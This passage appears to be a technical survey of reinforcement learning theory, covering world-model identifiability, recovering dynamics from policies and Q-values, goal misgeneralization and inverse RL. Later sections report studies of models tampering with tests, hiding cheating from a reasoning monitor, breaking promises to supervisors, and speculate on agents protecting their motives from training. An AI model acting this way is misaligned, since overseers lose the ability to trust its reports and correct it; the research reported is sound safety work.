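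In cases that started where training data were sparse, success rose from 80% to 89% after one epoch and then stopped improving, so the task wasn't simply too easy for further progress. On a second task, moving between two rooms, further training cut the prediction error by 93% with no detectable change in success. Because each evaluation used only 50 test cases, Cheung and He could rule out a large benefit but could not have detected one smaller than about 4 to 7 percentage points.

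Ranking models by accuracy can even put them in the wrong order for planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three checkpoints on the two-room task. The more accurate ones planned better when the goal was near, but when it was far away, the two most accurate did worse than random actions. The checkpoints also differed in how much context they used, so accuracy may not have been the cause. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), a follow-up, attributes the problem to the planner's objective. Planning reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away, and it argues that closing this gap required no change to the model. If so, some of the divergence between accuracy and planning performance comes from how the planner scores its plans, and a better model wouldn't remove it.

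### What data cannot settle

An agent can estimate the result of any action it has tried often, although no amount of data can prove that two actions are exactly equal in value. It may also learn nothing about one action from data about another. Suppose the agent has records only of going Up in the fork, and knows that action a in s2 now gives a reward of 3. Down leads to s2 with an unknown probability p and otherwise ends the episode, so it is worth 2.7p, compared with 0.9 for Up. Down is better if p is above 1/3, but however many records of Up the agent has, p could still be anything from 0 to 1.

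Even many records of both actions may not show which is better if something hidden affected both the choice of action and the outcome. Suppose an agent chooses once between Up and Down. Up always gives a reward of 0.6, while Down gives 1 when a certain light is on and 0 when it is off. The light is on half the time. A previous operator could see the light and chose Down only when it was on, so the records show a reward of 1 every time for Down, but they don't mention the light. An agent that can't see the light and always chooses Down would get 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 from Up.

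The same records fit a world with no light, where Down always gives a reward of 1 and the operator chose by tossing a coin. Up is optimal in the first world and Down in the second. More records of the same kind would never distinguish the two worlds. The records show Down's reward in only half of the episodes. In the other half, it could have been anything from 0 to 1, so Down's average reward could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. To narrow this range, someone would have to record the light or choose between Up and Down at random, regardless of the light.

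An agent can respond to such a set of possible worlds by assuming the worst, averaging over the set with a prior, or exploring.

| Response | Down never tried (worth 0 to 2.7; Up 0.9) | Hidden light (Down worth 0.5 to 1; Up 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Up | Up |
| Average, if every value is equally likely | Down, worth 1.35 | Down, worth 0.75 |
| Exploratory | try Down and count how often it reaches s2 | choose by coin toss for a while |

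In the first problem, the pessimistic agent always goes Up, which guarantees 0.9. If every p is equally likely, it earns 0.6 less per episode on average than an agent that knows p, while the agent that averages over p always goes Down and earns only 0.15 less. But if the prior is wrong and p is 0, the averaging agent earns nothing.

The agent can replace the guess with evidence by exploring. Trying Down 20 times loses at most 18 in total reward compared with going Up, and gives an estimate of p with a standard error of at most about 0.11. This is worthwhile if hundreds of episodes remain. The agent can't explore if it has only a fixed set of records, and exploring may be a terrible idea if Down could cause irreversible harm, as in the trap experiment by Aryal and colleagues.

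Agents that plan from a fixed dataset have an additional reason for pessimism, because a planner tends to choose actions whose value the model overestimates. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 0, and the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking action will appear to be worth about 1.5 on average. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* makes the related point that planners evaluate states that candidate actions would reach, which are often unlike anything in the data. Wang and colleagues note that methods that learn a model from a fixed dataset use pessimism to reduce the effect of the model's errors.

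Sampling existing data from sparse regions more often may not help much. On the block-pushing task, Cheung and He found that the model's predictions and planning were both worse where data were sparse. They then increased those regions' share of training samples from 27% to 44% without collecting new data. Neither planning success there nor the error in the block's predicted position changed detectably.

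### What one optimal policy reveals

If many world models lead to the same policy, someone who sees only the policy can't tell which of them is correct. Harwood and colleagues calculate how much an observer can learn from the policy, starting from a uniform prior over all possible dynamics for n states and m actions. Learning which deterministic policy is optimal for a known reward then gives exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the dynamics.

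With 10 states and 4 actions, a deterministic policy takes 10 × 2 = 20 bits to specify, 2 for the action in each state. The dynamics have 360 free parameters, because each of the 40 state-action pairs has 10 next-state probabilities that must add up to 1, which leaves 9 free. The policy therefore provides an average of one eighteenth of a bit per parameter.

The proof uses a symmetry between policies. For any two policies, we can swap the transition probabilities of their chosen actions in every state where they differ. The second policy then has the same effects the first had before the swap, so if the first was optimal in the old world, the second is optimal in the new one. The swap also preserves volume in the space of possible worlds. With n states and m actions, all mⁿ policies are therefore optimal in equally large sets of worlds, and these sets barely overlap because almost every world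 has only one optimal policy. With 10 states and 4 actions, learning the optimal policy narrows the possible worlds to 1/4¹⁰ of the original volume, or about one millionth.

The count is the same for any reward that depends only on the state and isn't the same everywhere. The prior doesn't have to be uniform, as long as relabelling the actions leaves it unchanged. If someone already expected certain policies to be optimal, learning the policy would give less information on average. Under any prior, the average is at most 20 bits, because there are only 4¹⁰ deterministic policies here.

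A single policy reveals so little because it shows only which action is best in each state, and not by how much or why.

### What an agent with many goals reveals

An agent that can pursue many different goals reveals much more. Richens and colleagues study an agent that receives a goal made up of steps to complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences. The *depth* n of the goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. Suppose the agent's chance of achieving any goal up to depth n is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that its policy determines every transition probability P with an error of at most

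√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and an agent that never does worse than the best policy (δ = 0), the bound is √(0.5/100), or about 0.07. Reducing it to 0.01 would require goals of depth 5,001. Even a quite unreliable agent's policy can reveal its environment, but the goals must be deeper. If δ is 0.99, a depth of 10,001 gives the same bound of 0.07.

The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. With P = 0.001 and the original depth of 101, the error bound is about 0.0045, more than four times P. An agent can therefore meet the requirement without knowing much about unlikely transitions.

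The method of extracting P is to give the agent either-or goals. Suppose the fork restarts after each episode, and Up now leads to s1 with an unknown probability P and otherwise to s2. The agent starts in s1, where a and b have the same effect, and receives this goal:

- *Either* choose a now, and then reach s1 at most k times in the next 20 attempts at going Up.
- *Or* choose b now, and then reach s1 more than k times in those 20 attempts.

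A competent agent picks whichever outcome is more likely, so its first action shows whether the number of successes will probably be above k. The questioner then repeats the question with different values of k. If P is 0.35, the chance of at most 6 successes is 42% and the chance of at most 7 is 60%. The agent therefore chooses b when k is 6 and a when k is 7, which gives an estimate of 7/20 = 0.35. The questioner can get this estimate from the agent's first actions alone, without observing what Up does.

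The proof assumes that the agent can reach any state from any other and that it observes the state fully. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on varying amounts of experience from random actions. At every depth, each agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee of accuracy. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average. Their error shrank roughly as 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent's average shortfall stayed within 4%.

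The result requires goals that extend beyond the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that if an optimal agent's goals all concern the next state, its policy puts no bound on any transition probability. If such an agent goes Up when asked to reach s1 immediately, Up must be at least as likely as Down to get there. But the agent would go Up whether the probabilities were 2% and 1% or 99% and 98%. With a longer goal, the questioner can compare an unknown probability with a known number of successes, and so measure that probability.

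The theorem shows that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. It also recovers the real dynamics, not the agent's beliefs about them. Recovering the beliefs would require assuming that the agent performs well according to its own model.

Cifuentes extends the result to agents that randomise, provided δ is below ½. An agent with δ = ½ could answer every either-or question by tossing a fair coin, which would reveal nothing. When δ is below ½, a competent agent must choose the likelier option with probability above ½ whenever the difference in likelihood is large enough. For P = 0.5 and 100 attempts, Cifuentes's bound on the error is about 0.07 if δ is 0, and 0.12 if δ is 0.4.

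Cifuentes's result for partly observed worlds holds even if the agent observes nothing, because the goals refer to real states and have no deadline. An agent that moves at random will eventually make the required attempts without knowing it, so only its first decision requires knowledge. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if delay were penalized. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know the underlying world, and what one could recover from such an agent remains an open question.

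Cifuentes also finds simpler questions that reduce the error faster. The agent chooses between succeeding once and failing s times in a row. If P is 0.2, seven failures in a row have a probability of 21% and eight have a probability of 17%. A perfect agent therefore prefers the failures when s is 7 and the single success when s is 8. These two answers imply that P is between about 0.188 and 0.203. With goals of this form, the error shrinks roughly as (log n)/n instead of 1/√n.

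### Recovering the model from Q-values

Many agents store Q-values, which contain more information than the choices based on them. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) use these values to solve for the dynamics. Their method, *P-learning*, keeps the Q-values fixed and adjusts a model of the world until it satisfies the Bellman equation, whereas Q-learning uses the same equation to adjust the Q-values to a fixed world.

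One goal may not be enough. In the fork, suppose again that Up leads to s1 with probability P and otherwise to s2. Since both states are worth 1, the equation for Up is

0.9 = 0.9 × [P × 1 + (1 − P) × 1],

which holds for every P. Now give the agent a second goal for which s1 is worth 1 and s2 is worth 0. The Q-value of Up for this goal is 0.9P, which determines P.

In general, each goal gives one linear equation for the next-state probabilities of each action. Letcher and colleagues prove that, if outcomes are random and there are finitely many states, having as many goals as states is enough to determine these probabilities for almost every choice of rewards. Fewer goals are enough if each action can lead to only a few states. With N possible next states, N − 1 goals are enough if we know which states they are, and 2N − 1 if we don't. In a deterministic world, one goal is enough for almost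 every reward, though not in the original fork, because almost every reward gives each possible next state a different value.

Q-values for more policies and discount factors can't always replace Q-values for more rewards. For any number of states from four up, Letcher and colleagues construct worlds whose dynamics can't be determined even from the Q-values of every policy at every discount factor for a single reward.

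In their experiments, a few goals were often enough to extract the world model. In a grid of four connected rooms, one goal was enough when moves were deterministic, four when wind could push the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could teleport at random. In Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, they trained agents on only four target positions for the fingertip. The learned Q-values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. New policies trained entirely inside that model were nearly optimal in the real simulator, even at reaching a target velocity, although the original agent had trained only on positions.

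Agents with different goals can also have similar models. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, one agent trained on position goals and another on velocity goals. By squared error, the models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. The agents seem to have learned nearly the same model, including most of its mistakes.

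## Which policy training produces when several earn the same reward

The two MountainCar agents learned nearly the same model of the world although they had different goals. Agents that train in the same world on the same reward can also end up with different policies. If those policies earn about the same, the reward can't explain which one an agent learned, so the explanation must lie in its training: where the agent started, what it tried, which situations it met and how the optimiser updated it.

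### How training settles the fork

Suppose an agent learns the original fork by *policy gradient*, which repeatedly adjusts the action probabilities in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. Let p be the probability of Up in s0 and q the probability of a in s2. The agent fails only if it goes Down and then picks b, so its expected reward is

0.9 × [1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)].

Up and Down are worth the same to an agent that never makes a mistake in s2. While a learner still makes mistakes there, Up is better and p rises. As q approaches 1, Up's advantage disappears and p almost stops changing.

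The value at which p gets stuck depends on the agent's starting policy. Most such algorithms store a choice between two actions as a number and turn it into a probability with a logistic curve. If the steps are small, f(p) − f(q) then stays constant throughout training, where f(x) = ln[x/(1 − x)] − 1/x. The table gives the value of p, calculated from this relation, when the agent's expected reward comes within 0.001 of the maximum.

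| Starting chance of Up | Starting chance of a in s2 | Chance of Up at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 97% |
| 50% | 99% | 66% |
| 10% | 50% | 27% |

All three agents have the same world, reward and score. Longer training would raise p further for each agent, but more and more slowly, so the result also depends on when training stops.

Real algorithms estimate the gradient from sampled episodes, which adds noise. Suppose the agent already picks a in s2 every time, so that every episode earns 0.9. A simple algorithm makes whichever action the agent took, Up or Down, more likely in proportion to the reward. These changes cancel on average, but chance differences accumulate, and the agent can drift until it nearly always makes the same choice. If the algorithm first subtracts the average reward, the result is zero for every episode, so p doesn't change. Subtracting the average doesn't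 affect which policies are optimal, but it can change which one the agent follows. Xu argues that sampling noise helps explain why repeated training runs of language models differ.

Up and Down earn the same reward, so extra experience won't break the tie between them; only a change to the objective can. In s2, however, the reward favours a over b, though an agent that always goes Up never learns this. More varied training would correct a mistaken choice of b.

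Either situation can arise even when the reward is exactly what the designer wanted. A reward that leaves out something the designer cares about may create ties or favour the wrong policy.

### Goals that come apart after training

*Goal misgeneralization* happens when an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. In the best-known case, from 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues modified CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the agent for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it after training, the agent still ran to the right. "Collect the coin" and "run right" had earned the same reward in every training level, but would have earned different rewards if the coin had been elsewhere. Placing the coin elsewhere in 2% of the training levels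 was enough to prevent the problem.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how rare such revealing levels can be. In one of their three tasks, a mouse in a maze gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. They varied the share of training levels with the cheese elsewhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested the agents on such levels. With ordinary training, which samples levels at random, agents went for the corner unless about 1 in 10 training levels had the cheese elsewhere. In a similar task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1 in 100 was enough.

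If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the right goal differs from the corner in a share α of the levels, an agent that always heads for the corner scores on average at most α below a perfect agent. Training that only gets within ε of the best score can therefore settle on the wrong goal whenever α is no larger than ε. Perfect optimisation would rule out that goal for any positive α, but real training runs don't optimise perfectly.

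Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training for *minimax expected regret* instead. An adversary looks for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return, and the agent trains on those. If the agent can tell which level it is in, some policy is optimal in all of them, so the smallest possible worst-case shortfall is zero. An agent within ε of that minimum falls at most ε short of the best possible return in any level, and so in any mixture of levels it might meet later, however rare those levels were in the original training distribution.

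In practice, the adversary has to find the revealing levels and estimate the shortfall. In the corner task, every regret-based method tested learned the right goal when 1% of the levels were revealing. The strongest method, which could edit levels and had the exact best return for each, learned the right goal in all three tasks at every nonzero share of revealing levels tested. But in a harder task with keys and chests, the same level editor did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best return from the agent's past results. The agent rarely got high returns by chance in the revealing levels, so the adversary had little information for its estimates.

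Even a perfect adversary depends on the reward being correct in the rare levels. If the reward gives two policies the same return in every level, neither has any regret, and the adversary cannot find a level that separates them.

### Predicting what an agent will pursue

If training leaves several goals open, one could try to predict which the agent will adopt. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach a single object in a maze, such as a red cross. An agent would earn the same reward there whether it sought red things, crosses or any object at all. They trained 12 agents on one goal each and 96 on two goals in succession. They then had each agent choose between two objects, testing all 276 pairs of 24 objects in 100 mazes per pair. Some of the colours and shapes were new to the agents.

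The agents' choices were fairly orderly. Brown and Young used three quarters of an agent's choices to fit a score for each object, and in 90% of the remaining pairs the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour, which agrees with earlier findings about this type of neural network. The agents also didn't just pursue the last goal they had trained on.

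Brown and Young introduce *latent policy gradients* to predict the choices from the training history alone. Each feature, such as red or cross, has a value, and an object's value v is the sum of the values of its features. If the object is the only one present, the agent reaches it with probability eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). Simulated training raises the goal's value to a fixed ceiling, and features that the network learns easily get a larger share of the increase.

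For example, suppose the ceiling is 4, all values start at 0, and "cross" takes a share four times as large as any colour's.

| Training goals | Value of red | Value of black | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| red cross | 0.8 | 0 | 3.2 |
| black cross | 0 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| red cross, then black cross | 0.8 | 0.16 | 3.84 |
| black cross, then red cross | 0.16 | 0.8 | 3.84 |

After training on the red cross, the agent values a black cross at 3.2. Training on the black cross adds only the missing 0.8, and four fifths of that goes to "cross". The agent therefore learns to value black much less than it would have without the earlier training, and it keeps its value for red. In a later choice between a red ring and a black ring, the odds are e^0.64, or about 1.9 to 1, in favour of red, even though the agent's most recent goal was black. Reversing the training order gives the same odds in favour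 of black.

Brown and Young found all of these patterns in their real agents: old values persisted, repeated features grew stronger, and existing values inhibited new ones. Their full model also allows for confusion between features. It has 57 parameters, which they fitted once to a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with distracting objects in the maze. When they fitted it only to agents with one training stage, it still predicted the two-stage agents better than the alternatives they tried. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, though, so order seems to explain only a small part of the variation. They used one algorithm and one type of network. They also trained each agent with a single random seed, so they can't separate the effects of training history from luck for any particular agent.

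### Which language model failures are ties

A reward for a correct final answer gives a huge number of different responses the same score, so ties should be common when developers train language models this way. Xu collects several experiments as evidence that they are, but some are much better evidence than others.

The closest example to a real tie comes from a method for controlling response length by Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck (2025). If only correctness counts, two correct answers of different lengths earn the same reward. Aggarwal and Welleck put a target length in the prompt and subtracted 0.0003 from the reward for each token by which the response missed it. The models learned to follow the target, and at every length they solved more mathematics problems than a baseline that used a hard limit on tokens. The penalty doesn't only break ties, however. Missing by 100 tokens lowers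 the reward by only 0.03, but a correct answer that misses by 3,400 tokens earns less than a wrong answer of the target length.

Instruction-following is a less clear case. Fu and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics problems with constraints on the output, before and after training that rewarded reasoning. Xu reports that Qwen2.5-7B's share of correct answers rose from 13.6% to 28.4%, while its share of responses that satisfied every constraint fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. Three other Qwen models changed in the same directions. A correct answer gets the same reward whether or not it obeys the constraints, so policies that obey them and policies that don't can tie for optimal. But a model that solves 28% of the problems is far from optimal, and its training may have favoured disobedience, for instance if some constraints made the problems harder. The experiment shows that the reward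 was incomplete, but it doesn't show that a tie caused the decline.

Cheating on programming tasks can earn more reward than honest work, so the two aren't tied. OpenAI's o3-mini was trained with a grader that checked only whether the code passed its tests, so cheating earned strictly more wherever the model couldn't solve a problem honestly. The model learned to tamper with the tests, with attempts approaching 80%. A stricter grader that penalised tampering produced a model that didn't cheat. In a related experiment, researchers penalised the model whenever a monitor spotted signs of cheating in its written reasoning, which left the reward for hidden cheating unchanged. The model solved more tasks honestly, but it also learned to cheat without mentioning it, and the monitor then caught almost none of the remaining cheating.

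Xu also tested experimentally whether small changes in a reward can have large effects. Xu first trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B on prompts about safety, human values and general topics, with a separate reward model for each. Xu then trained a second model with a slightly modified safety reward, and a third with the original rewards but without about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as safe or unsafe. Both differed considerably from the first model on safety and values benchmarks that weren't part of the training.

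We would expect this if the original policy was one of several with nearly equal reward, but nobody measured whether it was. The comparison uses one model per condition, and Xu says that noise in the optimiser can make identical runs diverge. Xu also reports that two training frameworks gave similar results, which makes noise a somewhat less likely explanation. The third model is probably more interesting, because its result suggests that the data can influence the choice of policy even when the rewards stay the same.

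### Whether models learn to seek reward

An agent whose goal is to do what its developers intend will behave identically to one whose goal is a high score from its *grader* (the automated process that scores its outputs), as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They measured this by changing the model's beliefs.

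They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers single quotation marks in code and users who prefer double ones. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. If both copies switch to the quotation marks their grader supposedly prefers, the grader has more influence on the model than the users do. The documents had to describe the users' preference too, because a helpful model might otherwise infer that users want the same thing as the grader. If the preferences had appeared in the prompt instead, the model might have recognised that it was being tested.

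Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, OpenAI's leadership and users, respectively. It correctly identified whom the first two favoured, but the model trained to please users came out slightly on the grader's side in three of four evaluations. They attribute this to weak training of that model.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence grew during the run, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The results changed much less when the documents set two of those other parties against each other. The rise in the grader's influence was clear on two of the four main evaluations but mixed on the other two.

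In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found it couldn't complete its task without it. In one condition, the documents said the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, they said the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task completed at all costs.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards completion | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty |
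|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and a second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. They show that it would mostly stop if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even when its developers supposedly didn't want honesty.

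These results come from a single training run, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. But they found the same tendency in models that others had trained to exploit flaws in their rewards. For one style of code, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version trained this way. For Kimi K2.5, the increase was smaller, from 2 points to 15.

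Reward-seeking is harder to remove than a habit of running to the corner. Moving the cheese exposes an agent that pursues the corner, but an agent that pursues reward will go wherever the cheese is. In every situation that the grader scores, a capable reward-seeker earns as much as a well-intentioned agent if the grader is accurate, and more if the grader makes mistakes. More varied training doesn't separate the two, because the difference appears only where behavior isn't graded, or where the agent believes it isn't.

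### What selects a motive

The *behavioural selection model* is an attempt to predict motives despite this problem. On this view, a pattern of reasoning becomes more common in training the more it causes behaviour that training reinforces. How common it ends up also depends on a prior, meaning how readily the model would have reasoned that way in the first place. The structure resembles Bayes' rule, with reinforcement in place of evidence. If two motives lead to equally rewarded behaviour, the prior determines which becomes more common. "Motive" here means whatever best predicts the model's choices, so the theory doesn't require any particular mechanism inside the network.

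*Physics of RL* builds a toy mathematical model of the idea and uses it to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more diverse training must be for it to become dominant, and this threshold is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

A simple count gives a boundary of the same shape. Suppose a model trains in N environments, and each has its own successful trick, which the model tries 5% of the time. In every environment, the model also thinks about the grader 0.1% of the time, and this always works. If the model makes one attempt in each environment, each trick is reinforced 0.05 times on average, and thinking about the grader is reinforced 0.001 × N times. This general strategy is therefore reinforced more than any single trick once N exceeds 50. If it were ten times rarer at the start, it would need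 more than 500 environments.

The count assumes that success in one environment makes the strategy more likely in all the others, which may not be true. A comment on *Physics of RL* notes this assumption and credits the post with introducing another factor, *learnability*. Training might favor some motives because models with those motives improve faster. A model that reasons explicitly about reward could discover effective strategies sooner, even if its first attempts are poor.

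In December 2026, researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *trait selection decomposition*, a framework for measuring these pressures. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes it as a quantitative account of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning, and reports tests across several models and training pipelines. The aim is to identify the pressures that make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address them. Such measurements are badly needed. Without an independent estimate of the prior, the behavioural selection model predicts very little, because almost any outcome could be attributed to a prior that favoured it.

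Even if selection favours general motives, the motive it produces may not be reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of several motives that training would reinforce equally. In the count above, a model that aimed to have its behaviour reinforced, or to be the version its developers deploy, would do as well as one that aimed at a high score. Redwood Research also considers it far from certain that any of these motives will arise. One way to avoid them is *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt explicitly permits behaviour that would otherwise count as cheating. A well-intentioned model can then earn nearly as much reward as one that cares only about its score.

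Training can reinforce only what the model tries. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* applies this to motives, arguing that exploration determines which of them are exposed to the reward. If a model never thinks about the grader, the strategy of doing so gets no reinforcement, however well it would have worked. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies how the starting point affects training and describes rich-get-richer dynamics, in which an early lead tends to grow. Similarly, a trick that the model tries 5% of the time gets 50 times as much reinforcement in its own environment as a strategy it tries 0.1% of the time, even if both always succeed. This gives developers a reason to shape a model's motives before the main reinforcement learning begins.

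In the behavioural selection model, training also acts on the agent. A sufficiently capable agent might understand how training changes it and choose its behaviour partly to protect its existing motives. It would then score as well as any reward-seeker, and its final motives would depend on which ones it had when it first became able to protect them.

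## Inferring the reward from a policy and a world model

An observer may know an agent's world and behaviour but not its reward, which inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer from the behaviour. Economists do this with workers who choose between jobs, and engineers do it with expert drivers and pilots. Copying the policy is enough to imitate the agent in its present world, but the reward becomes useful when the world changes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that predicting the agent's actions in a new setting may require its specific reward, not just any reward that fits its past behaviour.

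### The rewards that fit an optimal policy

Suppose the observer knows the fork's dynamics and discount factor, and correctly assumes that the agent is optimal. The agent goes Up and would pick a in both s1 and s2. A reward of zero for everything fits this policy, because it makes every policy optimal. If some other reward fits, so does twice that reward. Many rewards that aren't multiples of one another also fit.

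Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out in 2000 exactly which rewards fit. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their condition for a reward R that depends only on the state. A policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every state.

P_π is the matrix of next-state probabilities under the policy, P_a is the same matrix for an agent that always takes a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the policy's value in each state. The condition therefore requires that the next states reached by the policy's action be worth at least as much, on average, as those reached by any other action. Since the policy is fixed, its value is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so every condition is a linear inequality. The reward functions that satisfy all of them form the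 *feasible set*.

In the fork, rewards also depend on the action, so the immediate rewards have to go into the comparison. That gives three conditions on six unknown numbers:

- r(s1, a) ≥ r(s1, b)
- r(s2, a) ≥ r(s2, b)
- r(s0, Up) + 0.9 r(s1, a) ≥ r(s0, Down) + 0.9 r(s2, a)

If each reward could be anything from −1 to 1, these conditions would hold for one eighth of all combinations, because each of the eight deterministic policies is optimal for an equal share. If the observer saw only episodes that start in s0, the feasible set would be larger. The agent would never visit s2, so the rewards there could be anything that didn't make Down better than Up.

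An agent reveals more about its reward if it sometimes takes each of its tied actions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows that each tie then gives an equation the reward must satisfy. In the original fork, the first and third conditions become equalities and the second becomes a strict inequality, which leaves four of the six numbers free.

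Amin and Singh separate this ambiguity into two kinds. The first comes only from how the reward is written, such as its unit or, in a problem that never ends, a constant added throughout. They remove it by rescaling every reward that isn't constant to run from 0 to 1. The second comes from observing too little of the agent's behavior. In one of their examples, an agent in a grid always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may be rewarded only at x, or it may also be rewarded at another square, y, and pass through y whenever that adds no steps. Observing the agent in a grid with different walls could show which is true.

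Traditional methods used a rule to pick one reward from the feasible set. Ng and Russell's rule favours rewards under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin, and it penalises large rewards. Such a rule yields a single reward, but the data don't support that reward over the others in the set.

### Why potential shaping is harmless

Potential shaping produces some of the most different-looking rewards in the feasible set. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, with zero for the end state, and add

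γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

to the reward for every step. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the dynamics.

The proof shows that most of the added terms cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return, where s₀ and s₁ are now the first two states the agent visits. The second step, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and the same happens at each later step. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left, and γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows. Every policy's return from a given state s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the order of the policies stays the same.

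In the fork, let Φ(s1) be 5 and let Φ be zero elsewhere. Going Up now pays 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 instead of 0, and both actions in s1 pay 1 − 5 = −4 instead of 1. The value of Up is

Q*(s0, Up) = 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9,

as before. Nothing about Down changes, so the tie remains.

Shaping doesn't generate the whole feasible set of an optimal policy. For example, raising the reward for b in s2 from 0 to 0.5 leaves the same actions optimal, but no choice of Φ produces this change, because shaping in the fork changes the rewards for both actions in s2 by the same amount.

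### An expert that randomises

An expert who makes occasional mistakes can reveal more than a perfect one, if the mistakes follow a known pattern. Suppose the expert maximises reward plus an entropy bonus at a known temperature τ. Its policy is the Boltzmann policy from the soft Bellman equation, so the odds between two actions show how far apart their values are:

τ ln π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

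Here, Q and V are the soft values. Replacing Q(s, a) with r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = τ ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over next states s′.

The observer knows π, P, γ and τ, but not V. Cao and colleagues prove that V could be any function of the state. Substituting any such function v for V in the formula gives a reward whose soft value is v and whose soft-optimal policy is π.

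One can check this by substitution. With the new reward, r(s, a) plus the discounted average of v equals τ ln π(a | s) + v(s). The soft maximum over actions is v(s) + τ ln Σ π(a | s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities add up to 1. So v solves the soft Bellman equation, which has only one solution.

If v and w are two such functions, their rewards differ by v − w in the current state minus γ times its average in the next state. This is potential shaping with Φ = w − v, so the ambiguity is exactly potential shaping. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk unknown numbers and the policy gives n(k − 1) independent constraints, which leaves n numbers free, one for each state. The reward can no longer be rescaled because the temperature is known. If it weren't, doubling both the reward and the temperature would give the same policy.

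Setting v to zero gives the simplest reward that fits, τ ln π(a | s). At τ = 0.5, the fork's expert goes Up 62% of the time and picks action a 50% of the time in s1 and 88% in s2.

| Action | True reward | Reward with v = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | −0.24 |
| Down | 0 | −0.49 |
| a in s1 | 1 | −0.35 |
| b in s1 | 1 | −0.35 |
| a in s2 | 1 | −0.06 |
| b in s2 | 0 | −1.06 |

The expert really prefers Up because both actions are good in s1. The second reward explains the preference by giving Up a higher immediate reward, as if the expert never looked ahead. Cao and colleagues remark that many IRL methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted expert. The mistake doesn't affect an ordinary agent in the same fork, because Up and Down are still tied under the second reward, at about −0.55 each.

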